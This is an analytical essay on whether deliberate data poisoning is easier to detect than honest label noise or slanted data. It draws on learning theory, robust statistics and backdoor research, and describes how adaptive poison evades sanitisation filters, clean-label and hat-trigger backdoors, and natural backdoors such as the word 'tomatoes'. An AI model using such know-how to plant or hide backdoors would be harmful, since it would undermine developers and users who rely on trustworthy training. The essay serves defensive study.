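# Is Deliberate Data Poisoning Easier to Catch than Honest but Unreliable Data?

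## The claim, its terms and the argument behind it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what an AI model learns. Training data also goes wrong without an attacker, because people mislabel things, facts go out of date, and writers favour their own side. A common intuition is that deliberate poisoning is easier to catch. The reasoning is that an attacker has to change the data to get a particular result, which should leave a trace, whereas honest errors are unplanned and scattered.

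Official and academic opinion is divided on this point. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, offers a version of the intuition that poisoning is easier to catch. It says that a slow change in a working system is more likely to come from drift, meaning that the world has changed since the training data was collected, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to come from an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that poisoned data is hard to tell apart from merely noisy data. Both could be right about different cases, because "poisoned", "unreliable" and "catch" can each mean several things.

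### How a model gets its data

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained on a vast general corpus, a stage called pretraining. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the usual sources: web crawls, code repositories, books, forums, scientific articles, product documentation and text that other models wrote. Web text goes through a fixed series of steps before it reaches the model. A crawler downloads pages, an extraction tool keeps the running text and discards menus and markup, and filters then remove duplicates and documents that a rule or classifier judges unfit. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures whether planted content survives these steps, which matters because a filter built only for quality may discard poison by accident.

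The developer later fine-tunes the model on much smaller datasets that it chooses, such as sample questions with good answers. Outside contractors often supply this material. Souly, Rando and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less well than that of tampering with the public web.

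Almost anyone can use the web route. The AI developer Anthropic notes that its models learn from personal websites and blog posts, among other texts. No team of people could read a modern pretraining corpus, so any detection before training depends mostly on software.

### Poisoned, unreliable and merely unusual data

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage, and dates the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. One goal is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything until nobody can use it. Another is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a pattern or a topic. NIST also lists targeted attacks, which change the model's output on a few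 chosen inputs. The closest equivalent in language models is a planted belief or preference, where the model repeats a false claim or disparages some party whenever the subject comes up. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 fine-tuning examples to make a model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative.

Unreliable data is training data that is wrong, low in quality or slanted, without intent to affect a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* calls this "passive contamination", as against "active poisoning". Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failed sensors as causes of wrong labels. Researchers tend to classify such problems separately from attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal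 Large Language Models*, treat hallucination (confident but false output, often caused by noisy or biased data) as mainly a reliability issue and not a security one. This separation may be part of why few experiments test the same detector on both kinds of bad data.

Unreliable data comes in several kinds, and they behave differently. Random error falls without a pattern, and in the simplest model of it each label in a two-way classification flips with some fixed probability η, below one half. Suppose a candidate rule is truly wrong on a share r of cases. It will disagree with the noisy labels on a share

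r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + (1 − 2η)r.

This disagreement rate grows with r, so given enough data the better rule still looks better. With η at 20%, a rule with 5% true error disagrees with the labels 23% of the time, and a rule with 10% true error disagrees 26% of the time. The noise narrows the gap from 5 percentage points to 3 but doesn't reverse it. With systematic error, the better rule may not look better even with plenty of data, because the errors all go in the same direction. Examples are a thermometer that reads two degrees high and an outdated figure that a thousand pages copied from one textbook. Low-quality text, such as spam, boilerplate or garbled extraction, may contain no false statements. Slanted data consistently favours one view or party, and can also consist entirely of true sentences.

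Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the examples open to corruption are selected. A poisoner can make a limited number of changes and chooses which examples to change. Under noise, those examples are selected at random, even in models where a malicious party then decides what to do with them. This definition is useful for proving theorems, and it also shows that an attacker's strength lies largely in being able to choose which examples to corrupt.

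Rare but correct data is neither poisoned nor unreliable. A page in a minority dialect or a paper on an obscure enzyme looks odd beside the rest of the corpus, but it is good data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* warns that aggressive filtering removes this sort of text. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, a short guide to the technique, reports the same problem with poison detectors and adds that it is hard to establish which unusual records count as poisoned.

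None of these categories can be reliably identified by how the data looks. If a nurse types 50 mg where the chart should have 5 mg, and a saboteur makes the same change on another ward, no test on the records alone can tell the mistake from the sabotage. Fawkes, a free tool with over 500,000 downloads by April 2021, alters people's photographs so that facial recognition systems trained on them fail. Its users are poisoning data by any ordinary definition, yet their motive is privacy, the pictures look normal and the names attached to them are right. (Poison of this kind, whose labels are correct to a human reader, is called clean-label.) *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia, link farms and search spam as older relatives of poisoning. These were aimed at readers and search rankings, so the text they left behind counts as unreliable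 data, although the same words would be poison if someone had placed them there for a model to learn. The abrupt-change rule in the NSA guidance has the same problem, because the guidance's own list of innocent causes of drift includes a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which is a very abrupt change.

### What it means to catch bad data

Before training, a person or program can flag a single record, such as a document or image, as suspect. A defender can also flag a source, such as a website, an account or a contractor, and distrust everything from it. This depends on provenance, which is information about where data came from and who could have changed it. If both fail, someone may still find the data's effect in the trained model. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the training examples responsible.

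Establishing intent is a separate task from finding false data, since a developer can delete a false record without knowing why it is false. Intent matters for what the developer does next, because a planted record, unlike a typing error, probably has others like it. The evidence of intent usually lies outside the text, in timing, coordination and the history of accounts. The NSA guidance recommends cryptographically signed records of a file's origin and edits, but notes that these do not show whether the content is true. Honest data involves no deception to uncover, so a fair comparison between the two threats has to rest on records, sources and effects.

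Three numbers describe how well a detector flags bad records. The detection rate is the share of bad records it flags, the false alarm rate is the share of good records it flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are bad. For example, a detector run on a corpus of 100,000 documents might have a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | 100 bad documents in the corpus | 10,000 bad documents in the corpus |
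|---|---|---|
| Bad documents flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
| Good documents flagged | 999 | 900 |
| Precision | 8% | 91% |

Both columns assume the same detector, with the same detection and false alarm rates, but in the column where bad documents are scarce, eleven out of twelve flags are mistakes. Poisoned documents are likely to be scarce, since a few hundred can be enough for a simple backdoor, while poor text is plentiful. So two threats with equal detection rates can differ greatly in how much work it takes to act on the flags.

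How much this matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025), a study of poisoned images, treats false alarms as a minor problem, because they only leave a person more pictures to review or remove, and treats missed poison as a serious one. This seems reasonable for an image collection of modest size, but in a corpus of a billion documents, a 1% false alarm rate would flag about ten million good ones.

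### The intuition as five premises

Stated as an argument, the case for thinking poison easier to catch runs as follows.

1. Poison must share a pattern in order to work, while honest error is diffuse.
2. Detectors find shared patterns.
3. Poison looks wrong to a reader, while slant looks ordinary.
4. Poison comes from few sources and slant from many.
5. Whatever slips through shows up in the trained model.

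A model learns a backdoor from repeated examples that tie the trigger to the behaviour. Those examples must resemble one another in some respect, so software that groups similar records might isolate them. NIST makes a similar point about data sanitisation, which means cleaning a dataset before training. It says the methods rely on poisoned samples being "typically different" from the regular ones. But differing from the rest of the corpus is a separate property from resembling one another, and different tools look for each. A lone typing error may be odd without resembling anything else. Thousands of pages with the same slant share a pattern, as do ordinary documents such as recipes. Together, premises 1 and 2 therefore give some reason to expect poison to be easier to catch than random error, but much less reason to expect it to be easier to catch than systematic error or slant.

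The argument becomes slanted at premise 3, which is plausible for crude attacks, such as a sentence that breaks off into gibberish or a picture of a dog labeled "cat". It does not hold for clean-label poison. Hershkovitz argues more generally that screening tools work poorly when an attacker has made the samples look valid.

Premise 4 concerns sources. A single attacker controls a limited number of sites and accounts, whereas the shared bias of a nation or a profession appears in the work of many people who have never met. The NSA guidance suggests using this difference as a defence by trusting a pairing of image and caption only when it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. This is sensible against a lone attacker, but it also accepts any mistake that is repeated on enough websites.

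NIST supports premise 5 only for attacks that aim to degrade the whole model. These usually show in standard measures such as accuracy, because the drop is large. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss the backdoor. The premise also lacks a necessary comparison with honest errors, which affect the trained model too.

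The argument compares poison with scattered error in premise 1, but with slant in premises 3 and 4. Somebody could accept all five premises and still have no view on whether poison is easier to catch than a wrong figure that everyone has copied in good faith.

### The adaptive attacker and the defender's last move

The main objection to the argument is that attackers can respond to filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested the common defence of removing anomalous points before training, and developed three attacks that get past a broad range of such filters. An adaptive attacker designs the poison to evade the defender's detector, whereas honest mistakes, such as a mistyped dose, don't change in response to it. A filter that finds 90% of typing errors this year will probably find about the same share next year,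 but a 90% detection rate against known poison is weak evidence of how well the filter will detect poison designed by someone who has studied it.

I would not want the contrast overdrawn.

Attackers who adapt to avoid detection may have to weaken their attack. NIST describes a trade-off between an attack's success and its detectability, and reports that sanitisation works better when poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. A filter may therefore do some good even if it catches nothing. Some producers of unreliable data also adapt. Search spammers have spent years making poor pages resemble good ones on the signals that ranking software uses, so a quality filter that relies on similar signals will probably receive text already adapted to them.

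The reply to the objection is that the poisoner has to move first. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) give the fullest version in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, using Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey. They model the contest as a game in rounds. Users alter their photographs and post them, the company training the model collects them, and from then on the users cannot change what the company holds. The company chooses its training method afterwards, so each altered picture has to defeat every future method as well as the present ones. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a recognition model published in March 2021, and LowKey failed against a model adapted from one that came out in the same month as LowKey. A company with access to the tools could also detect altered pictures with near-perfect accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues contrast this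 with evasion, where the defender commits to a finished model first and the attacker then adapts the inputs to it.

The 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute makes the same reply to defend publishing its results. In their ethics statement, Souly and colleagues write that the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender acts, and that the defender can then "adaptively inspect their dataset and the trained model". Anthropic's announcement goes further and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. The AI Security Institute's own short announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, does not make this argument and says only that more defensive work will be essential. Both versions of the reply are based on the order in which attacker and defender act, and the study did not test whether defenders who inspect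 last find the poison.

It is uncertain how far the reply carries over from faces to language models. The company in the facial recognition case could run the public tools itself and produce unlimited samples of the poison, which a developer facing a secret attacker cannot do. It could also fall back on old photographs, because faces change slowly, while a developer who wants a model to know recent events needs recent text. It is also unclear whether the defender really moves last. NIST describes attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in which the attackers acted after an initial release, counting on continuous updates to take in what they sent. The NSA guidance describes another problem, with datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content: someone can replace the material after the curator checks it and before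 the developer downloads it. The guidance recommends that the curator publish a digital fingerprint of each item, so that a changed file fails the comparison, but ordinary crawled pages have no original to fingerprint. Late discovery can also be expensive, since removing the poison's effect may mean retraining the model from scratch.

When the defender does move last, that advantage applies to honest errors too. A developer can recheck an old corpus with a better fact-checker just as well as with a better poison detector. Moving last can offset the attacker's ability to plan ahead, but it is not in itself a reason to expect a higher detection rate for poison than for mistakes. That conclusion depends on premise 1 and on whether poison can work without leaving something for a detector to find.

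## When deliberate corruption leaves a statistical trace

Premise 1 holds that poison must share a pattern to work, while honest error is diffuse. Computational learning theory, which studies how much corruption a learner can tolerate, supports the premise less than its terms "malicious" and "random" error suggest. Robust statistics, which studies how far a minority of bad records can shift an estimate before the data as a whole look wrong, supports it well, but only for one kind of attack.

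### Models of corrupted data

The usual setting is binary classification. Inputs come from a fixed but unknown distribution, a true rule labels each of them, and the learner must, with high probability, find a rule whose error on new inputs is below some target ε. In the noise models that Diochnos surveys, each example becomes open to corruption by chance, with probability η, and the models differ in what happens to it then.

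| Model | What happens when the coin lands heads |
|---|---|
| Random classification noise | The label flips |
| Massart noise | The label flips, but the coin's bias depends on the input and always stays below some bound under one half |
| Malicious classification noise | An adversary chooses the label, knowing what came before |
| Malicious noise | An adversary replaces the whole example, input and label |

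Random classification noise is the simple model of scattered error from the previous section. Massart noise is closer to human mistakes, since people find some inputs harder to label than others. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls a noise model "benign" if it affects all examples in the same way, and contrasts such models with adversarial ones.

In the nasty noise model, the adversary inspects the finished dataset and replaces up to a fixed number of examples of its choice. Diochnos counts this as poisoning because the adversary picks the points. Diochnos reports that Blanc and colleagues compared nasty with malicious noise and found that how much this freedom to choose adds depends on whether learning must work for every distribution of inputs or only for a specific one.

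### The Kearns and Li limit

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that, for nearly any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the rate of malicious noise reaches ε/(1 + ε). Diochnos gives a short proof that needs only two inputs, and a mail filter can illustrate it.

Suppose newsletters make up a share 1 − ε of the mail and invoices make up the remaining ε. There are two candidate rules. Both let newsletters through, but one lets invoices through and the other blocks them. A filter that is wrong about invoices has an error of exactly ε, which misses the target, so the learner has to find out which rule is true. Whenever the coin lands heads, the adversary submits an invoice with the wrong label. The learner then sees:

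- newsletters with the correct label, at a rate of (1 − η)(1 − ε);
- invoices with the correct label, at a rate of (1 − η)ε;
- invoices with the wrong label, at a rate of η.

The two rates for invoices are equal when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). At that noise rate, the learner sees as many invoices marked "pass" as "block", and it would see the same thing if the other rule were true. A learner that chooses the first rule 90% of the time when that rule is true will therefore also choose it 90% of the time when the other rule is true. A higher noise rate doesn't help the learner, because the adversary can return honest examples for the extra opportunities.

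For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. A typical batch of 2,100 messages would contain 1,900 newsletters, 100 invoices marked "pass" and 100 marked "block". A batch a hundred times larger would have the same proportions. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* notes that the limit holds for any sample size, and proves that learning takes many examples when the noise rate is just below it. If the noise rate is Δ below the limit, a learner with target error ε needs on the order of ε/Δ² examples, plus a term that grows with the complexity of the class of rules. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the first term.

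Random label noise is far easier to live with. A learner can tolerate it at any rate below 50%, because the true rule still disagrees with the labels least often, and the only cost is more data. For a finite class of N rules and a permitted failure probability δ, Diochnos proves that

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough. With 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 10,400 examples when 4.8% of labels are wrong, and about 212,000 when 40% are. The malicious rate that makes the target unreachable thus costs very little when the errors are random. Massart noise behaves similarly as far as the amount of data goes, since every input still gets its correct label more often than not.

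The word "malicious" is somewhat misleading here, because Kearns and Li also had ordinary faults in mind, including hardware errors and transmission equipment that fails in bursts. They used an adversary to represent the worst case so that they wouldn't have to assume errors take a convenient form. A billing system that kept resubmitting the same invoices with the wrong label would do as much damage to the learner as a saboteur.

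### Where the harm comes from

If an adversary can change only labels, the resulting errors are no more damaging than random ones, at least for a learner that uses empirical risk minimisation, meaning that it picks the rule that disagrees least with the training data. Diochnos presents a theorem of Sloan's that the number of examples sufficient under random label noise is also sufficient under malicious label noise at the same rate.

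We can model the adversary as restoring some labels after chance has flipped them at the rate η. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the true rule's count and changes a bad rule's count by one, up or down. The true rule's lead over the bad rule therefore either stays the same or grows by two. The adversary can do no better than leave every flipped label as it is, which is the same as random noise.

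In the mail example, the adversary's power came from being able to submit extra invoices. If it could only relabel messages as they arrived, about 4.8% of invoices would have the wrong label, and taking the majority label would give the right answer.

An attacker who chooses which labels to change regains much of that power. Diochnos gives an example with rules that assign one label to each of many small groups of inputs. The attacker selects groups that together hold just over 5% of the data and flips a bare majority of the labels in each. Empirical risk minimisation assigns the wrong label to all these groups, so its error exceeds 5%, although the attacker changed only slightly more than 2.5% of the labels. The same number of wrong labels spread at random would have almost no effect.

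Honest errors can be concentrated too. One wrong entry in a labelling manual would flip most of the labels in one category. Diochnos mentions that when an earlier model supplies the labels, it may be wrong more than half the time on some parts of the domain, a case that matters more as developers automate their labelling. In all these cases, the damage comes from the concentration of errors, which can be deliberate or accidental.

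Some experimental evidence supports the view that deliberate mislabelling is worse in practice. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, simulated a crowd of labellers using neural networks. The honest ones mislabelled about 7.6% of handwritten digits and about 9% of house numbers, while the dishonest ones supplied plausible wrong answers. Three leading methods for coping with honest label noise broke down as the dishonest share grew. A method that recorded who had labelled what performed much better, which supports tracking provenance rather than only inspecting the labels.

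The theorems above assume a learner that chooses from a limited class of rules, but large neural networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) studied models that do this in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, measuring harm as adversarial risk, the chance that some small change to an input makes the model err. By this measure, uniform random label noise is nearly as harmful as the worst possible poisoning at the same rate, given slightly more data and slightly larger changes to the input. They also found that human labellers' mistakes did less harm than uniform noise. However, the theory matches practice only loosely. They roughly estimate that their main guarantee, applied to handwritten digits, would need a number of training images that is 785 digits long, while experiments already show the effect with 50,000 images.

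### Surviving corruption and finding it

These theorems concern whether a learner can find a good rule despite bad data, not whether it can detect that data. A learner may do the first without identifying a single bad record.

Learning can sometimes make detection possible, though, and this helps the defender find random errors. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong at random and the learner has still found a rule with a true error of 2%. Flagging every example that disagrees with this rule would catch 98% of the wrong labels and wrongly flag 2% of the right ones, for a precision of about 92%. At the Kearns and Li limit, the defender has no such rule to compare against and so cannot tell which hundred invoices have the wrong label. Scattered honest error is therefore easier to flag in the simplest setting, where a true rule exists and the learner can find it.

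The defender in the mail example can still tell that something is wrong. Identical invoices have contradictory labels, which a fixed rule would never produce. Invoices also make up 9.5% of the batch instead of 5%, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew the normal figure. The corruption is visible in the dataset as a whole even though no individual record reveals it. Robust statistics describes this kind of trace precisely.

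### The best case for the intuition

Robust statistics began in the 1960s with work by Tukey and Huber, and its standard problem is to estimate an average when some share of the data is bad. When each record has a single measurement, the median does this well, since a few extreme values hardly move it. The problem is much harder when each record has many measurements. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why looking for odd individual records fails in this case.

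If records have k independent measurements, each with a variance of one, a typical record lies about √k from the average, because many small deviations add up. With 10,000 measurements, that distance is 100. An attacker who places 1% of the records at that distance, all in the same direction, moves the average by one unit. These records are no further out than typical ones, so a filter based on distance can't remove them without also discarding ordinary ones.

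The attack is detectable because the bad records share a direction. If they lay in random directions, their effects would largely cancel and the average would barely move. Diakonikolas and Kane call the harmful arrangement a "conspiracy" of outliers, and point out that a defender needs to find only the consequential outliers.

The size of the trace follows from a short calculation. Suppose a fraction p of the records shifts by a distance s in one direction and is otherwise like the rest. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) describes this assumption, that outliers are shifted copies of good data, as a prominent one in the field. The overall average moves by d = ps, so each shifted record has to move by s = d/p. Splitting the data into two groups a distance s apart adds p(1 − p)s² to the variance in that direction. Substituting d/p for s gives

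rise in variance = (1 − p)d²/p.

The table shows what this means if the average moves by half a unit, where the original variance is one.

| Share of records shifted | Shift in each of those records | Rise in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 24.75 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

The corruption shifts the average by the same amount in each case. If 1% of the records are responsible, the variance in the affected direction is almost 26 times what it should be, which would be hard to miss. If 90% are responsible, the variance rises by 3%. If every record shifts equally, the data keep exactly the same shape, and no calculation on them could reveal the change.

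The strongest support for premise 1 is that a small group has to submit extreme values in one direction to move an average, and those values leave a statistical trace. A bias that nearly everyone shares can move the average with only a slight shift in each record. For example, if a few paid reviewers ruin a restaurant's score, their reviews stand out from the others. But if all the reviewers come from a town that likes salty food, an analyst can discover that preference only by comparing their reviews with reviews from elsewhere.

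However, this calculation depends on how much of the data is bad and how strongly it skews the result, regardless of intent. A single faulty sensor among a hundred would stand out just as a lone attacker does, and a campaign that had placed its material in most of the available sources would be as hard to detect as a shared prejudice. The theory therefore normally assumes that less than half of the data is bad. Beyond that point, a filter that managed to separate the two groups would probably discard the good data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) allows for large amounts of bad data by requiring only a list of candidate answers, at least one of which should be good. Choosing from the list still requires information from outside the untrusted data.

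### Filtering by direction

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues turned this observation into an efficient algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Lai, Rao and Vempala independently published a related method the same year. An earlier paper, *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, had already used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, to remove outliers repeatedly.

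1. Compute the average of the data and the direction in which the variance is largest.
2. If that variance is no larger than clean data would show, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the centre along that direction.
4. Find a distance beyond which there are many more records than clean data would have, and remove those records.
5. Return to step 1 with what is left.

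Stopping at step 2 is safe because any poison that may remain can have little effect on the average. By the formula above, if no direction shows a rise of more than 0.1, shifted records can have moved the average by at most about 0.03 if they make up 1% of the data, and by at most about 0.1 if they make up 10%.

Attackers can adapt to ordinary filters, but this guarantee holds even against an adversary who has unlimited computing power and inspects all the data before deciding what to replace. Such an adversary can avoid the filter only by giving up most of the attack's effect. For averages, then, the trade-off between success and detectability that NIST describes can be proved mathematically.

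Diakonikolas and Kane say that the filter cannot remove only outliers, so it also discards some good records. In the basic version, the proof ensures that fewer than a third of the records removed in each round are good. A precision of two thirds is quite respectable for detection in a large corpus, but the guarantee depends on knowing what clean data look like.

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) tested the method on artificial data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% corruption. The filter's error was almost identical to that of an average taken over the good records alone, while the errors of simpler methods, such as discarding distant points, grew with the number of dimensions. The researchers first had to adjust the filter, because a direct implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They tuned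 the cut-off until the filter removed roughly the share of records assumed to be bad, so the user must have some idea of that share.

Another test of the filter used genetic data from more than a thousand Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when reduced to two dimensions. Adding a small number of false records destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed genuine records, especially those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four records, so the filter treated them as outliers. Other poison detectors also remove rare but correct data in this way.

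### Weak shifts and backdoors

All of this relies on the defender knowing how much the clean data should vary. That is reasonable for repeated measurements of one quantity, but clean text in a web corpus varies enormously in language, subject and style. High variance in one direction might therefore come from poison or from an ordinary topic such as cooking. When the theory assumes only an upper limit on the variance, rather than a bell-shaped distribution with a known spread, the unavoidable error rises from roughly p, the share of bad data, to roughly the square root of p. If p is 1%, the error rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

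Chance variation also hides weak shifts. If clean, bell-shaped data has a true variance of one in every direction, a sample of n records with k measurements each will still show a largest variance of about (1 + √(k/n))², because some directions vary more than others by chance. With 10,000 records and 100 measurements, the largest variance appears to rise by 0.21. Shifting 10% of the records by half a unit in one direction would raise the true variance in that direction by only about 0.02.

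More data helps with that problem only up to a point. Diakonikolas and Kane show that an error of about the size of p remains no matter how many records there are. Their proof resembles the invoice example. An adversary can take two datasets with slightly different true averages and make them identical by adding different bad records to each. A defender who wants only the average may not mind, since the hidden error is small.

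The most important limitation for language models is that a backdoor can work without moving any average. Suppose an attacker places 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million, and each lies 5 units out in some direction connected with the trigger. The average moves by about 0.00001 and the variance rises by about 0.00006. To move the average by half a unit, those documents would have to lie 200,000 units out. The same formula therefore shows that a small amount of poison is conspicuous if it has to move the average, but leaves very little trace if it doesn't. Defenders can improve their chances of detecting it by examining a smaller part of the data, where the poison makes up a larger share. Spectral signatures, a poison detection method, does this by examining a network's internal representations of one class at a time.

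The classic theory of learning doesn't cover such attacks either. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that early work, including that of Valiant and of Kearns and Li, considered only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want errors on particular inputs. In the mail example, the data also contained real invoices with correct labels, which worked against the adversary. An input containing a secret trigger may never occur in ordinary data, so there may be no correct examples to counteract the planted ones. The poisoned documents still share the trigger and the behaviour tied to it, but some results show that, without further assumptions, a defender cannot distinguish a planted regularity from a natural one.

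## Why a backdoor can look like a natural feature of the data

Premise 2 is that detectors find shared patterns. Many do, but training data is full of shared patterns, and the purpose of training is to learn them. A pattern detector catches poison only if the defender can tell planted patterns from natural ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack.

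### One dataset, two histories

Suppose that in a collection of animal photographs, hats appear almost only on cats. A model trained on it will probably treat a hat as evidence of a cat, so anyone can push the model towards a wrong answer by adding a hat to a picture of a dog. The pattern may have arisen naturally because cat owners dressed up their pets, or an attacker may have pasted hats onto some of the cats. With good enough editing, the files could be identical in both cases. A detector that has only the files must then give the same result for both, so it will either flag the natural collection as poisoned or miss the attack.

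Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. Every trigger is a feature under this definition, and a natural feature can act as a trigger without harming the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

The researchers planted a backdoor in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat pictures without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". The edited pictures were only somewhat realistic, though better editing tools could fix that. Nobody planted a tennis ball backdoor in the original ImageNet, but adding a small tennis ball to a picture can still make a model trained on it answer "tennis ball".

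The argument resembles the invoice example, in which two different rules produced the same data. It is weaker for crude triggers, such as a red square in 1% of the pictures, which would look odd to anyone who knows what photographs normally look like. But that knowledge comes from outside the dataset, and Khaddaj and colleagues say every detector needs an assumption of this sort.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a general version. Their detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and must decide whether someone replaced a share of the records. The poison is also assumed to differ greatly from clean data. Even so, if records can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no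 better than a coin toss. If the number of possible records is finite, a detector needs a minimum amount of training data to keep its error rate at or below 10%. That minimum is a few dozen records for a small table of flower measurements, but at least 10⁹⁴² for images of handwritten digits.

The numbers are this large because the theorem allows any kind of poison. An attacker could draw the poison from a secret list containing one in every thousand possible images, each as ordinary as the rest. The only sign of poisoning would be that some images repeat too often, and repeats are unlikely until the size of the dataset approaches the square root of the list's length. But the theorem doesn't require the poison to work, and images with nothing in common wouldn't teach a model to respond to a trigger. A real attacker has to plant something the model can learn, which gives a detector more to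 detect. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in specific scenarios, and conclude that people who design detectors must build in some knowledge of the attack or the data.

### What detectors assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by the assumptions behind them, which their designers often left unstated.

| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
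| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representations | An adaptive attacker makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | The poison is clean-label, so it does help |
| Every feature that matters appears in more examples than an attacker could alter | Important features appear in only a few examples |

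Spectral signatures, the method mentioned at the end of the previous section, relies on poisoned examples forming a separate group.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on pictures with some feature when k of its training pictures have that feature. The strength of the feature at k is

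g(k + 1) − g(k),

or the gain from one more such picture. For a backdoor, good performance means giving the answer the attacker wants. A trigger that nobody has planted should do nothing, so g(0) is low, while a successful attack makes g high once all the poison is in place. Somewhere in between, g has to rise steeply. If 500 poisoned pictures raise the attack's success rate from 0% to 100%, each adds 0.2 percentage points on average, whereas one more picture with some sky in it hardly changes anything. An attacker can't easily avoid this without weakening the attack, so the assumption is sturdier than one about the trigger's size or shape.

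This detection method takes a great deal of computing. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, to estimate how much each training picture affected the output on every other picture. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another and removed the 10% of the dataset that appeared most often in such groups. In one test, training on the remaining data instead of the full poisoned dataset raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 20% to 85%.

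The assumption failed in one of the researchers' eight settings, in which 5% of the data was poison. Random halves of that dataset contained so much poison that the backdoor already worked fully, so one more poisoned picture added nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. A poisoned picture outscored a clean one only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to 99% when the researchers trained on random samples of 30% of the data instead. They could recognise the problem because they knew which pictures were poison, which a defender wouldn't know.

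The assumption also fails if some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature by this measure, because a few extra pictures quickly improve the model's accuracy on it. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would make a more effective trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to single out the backdoor. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't help establish whether anyone has attacked.

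### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural backdoors, which arise in ordinary training on clean data, are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 of them in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed one model's classification of them as positive or negative in 90% of test cases. A patch covering less than 1% of the picture made an image classifier assign 94% of test pictures to a single class. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets.

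Natural backdoors cause false alarms in software that scans models for planted ones. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied a competition run by a US intelligence research agency, in which entrants had to pick out sabotaged models. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. They also describe a bird classifier that mistakes 78% of hummingbirds for juncos when someone adds a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak to the image.

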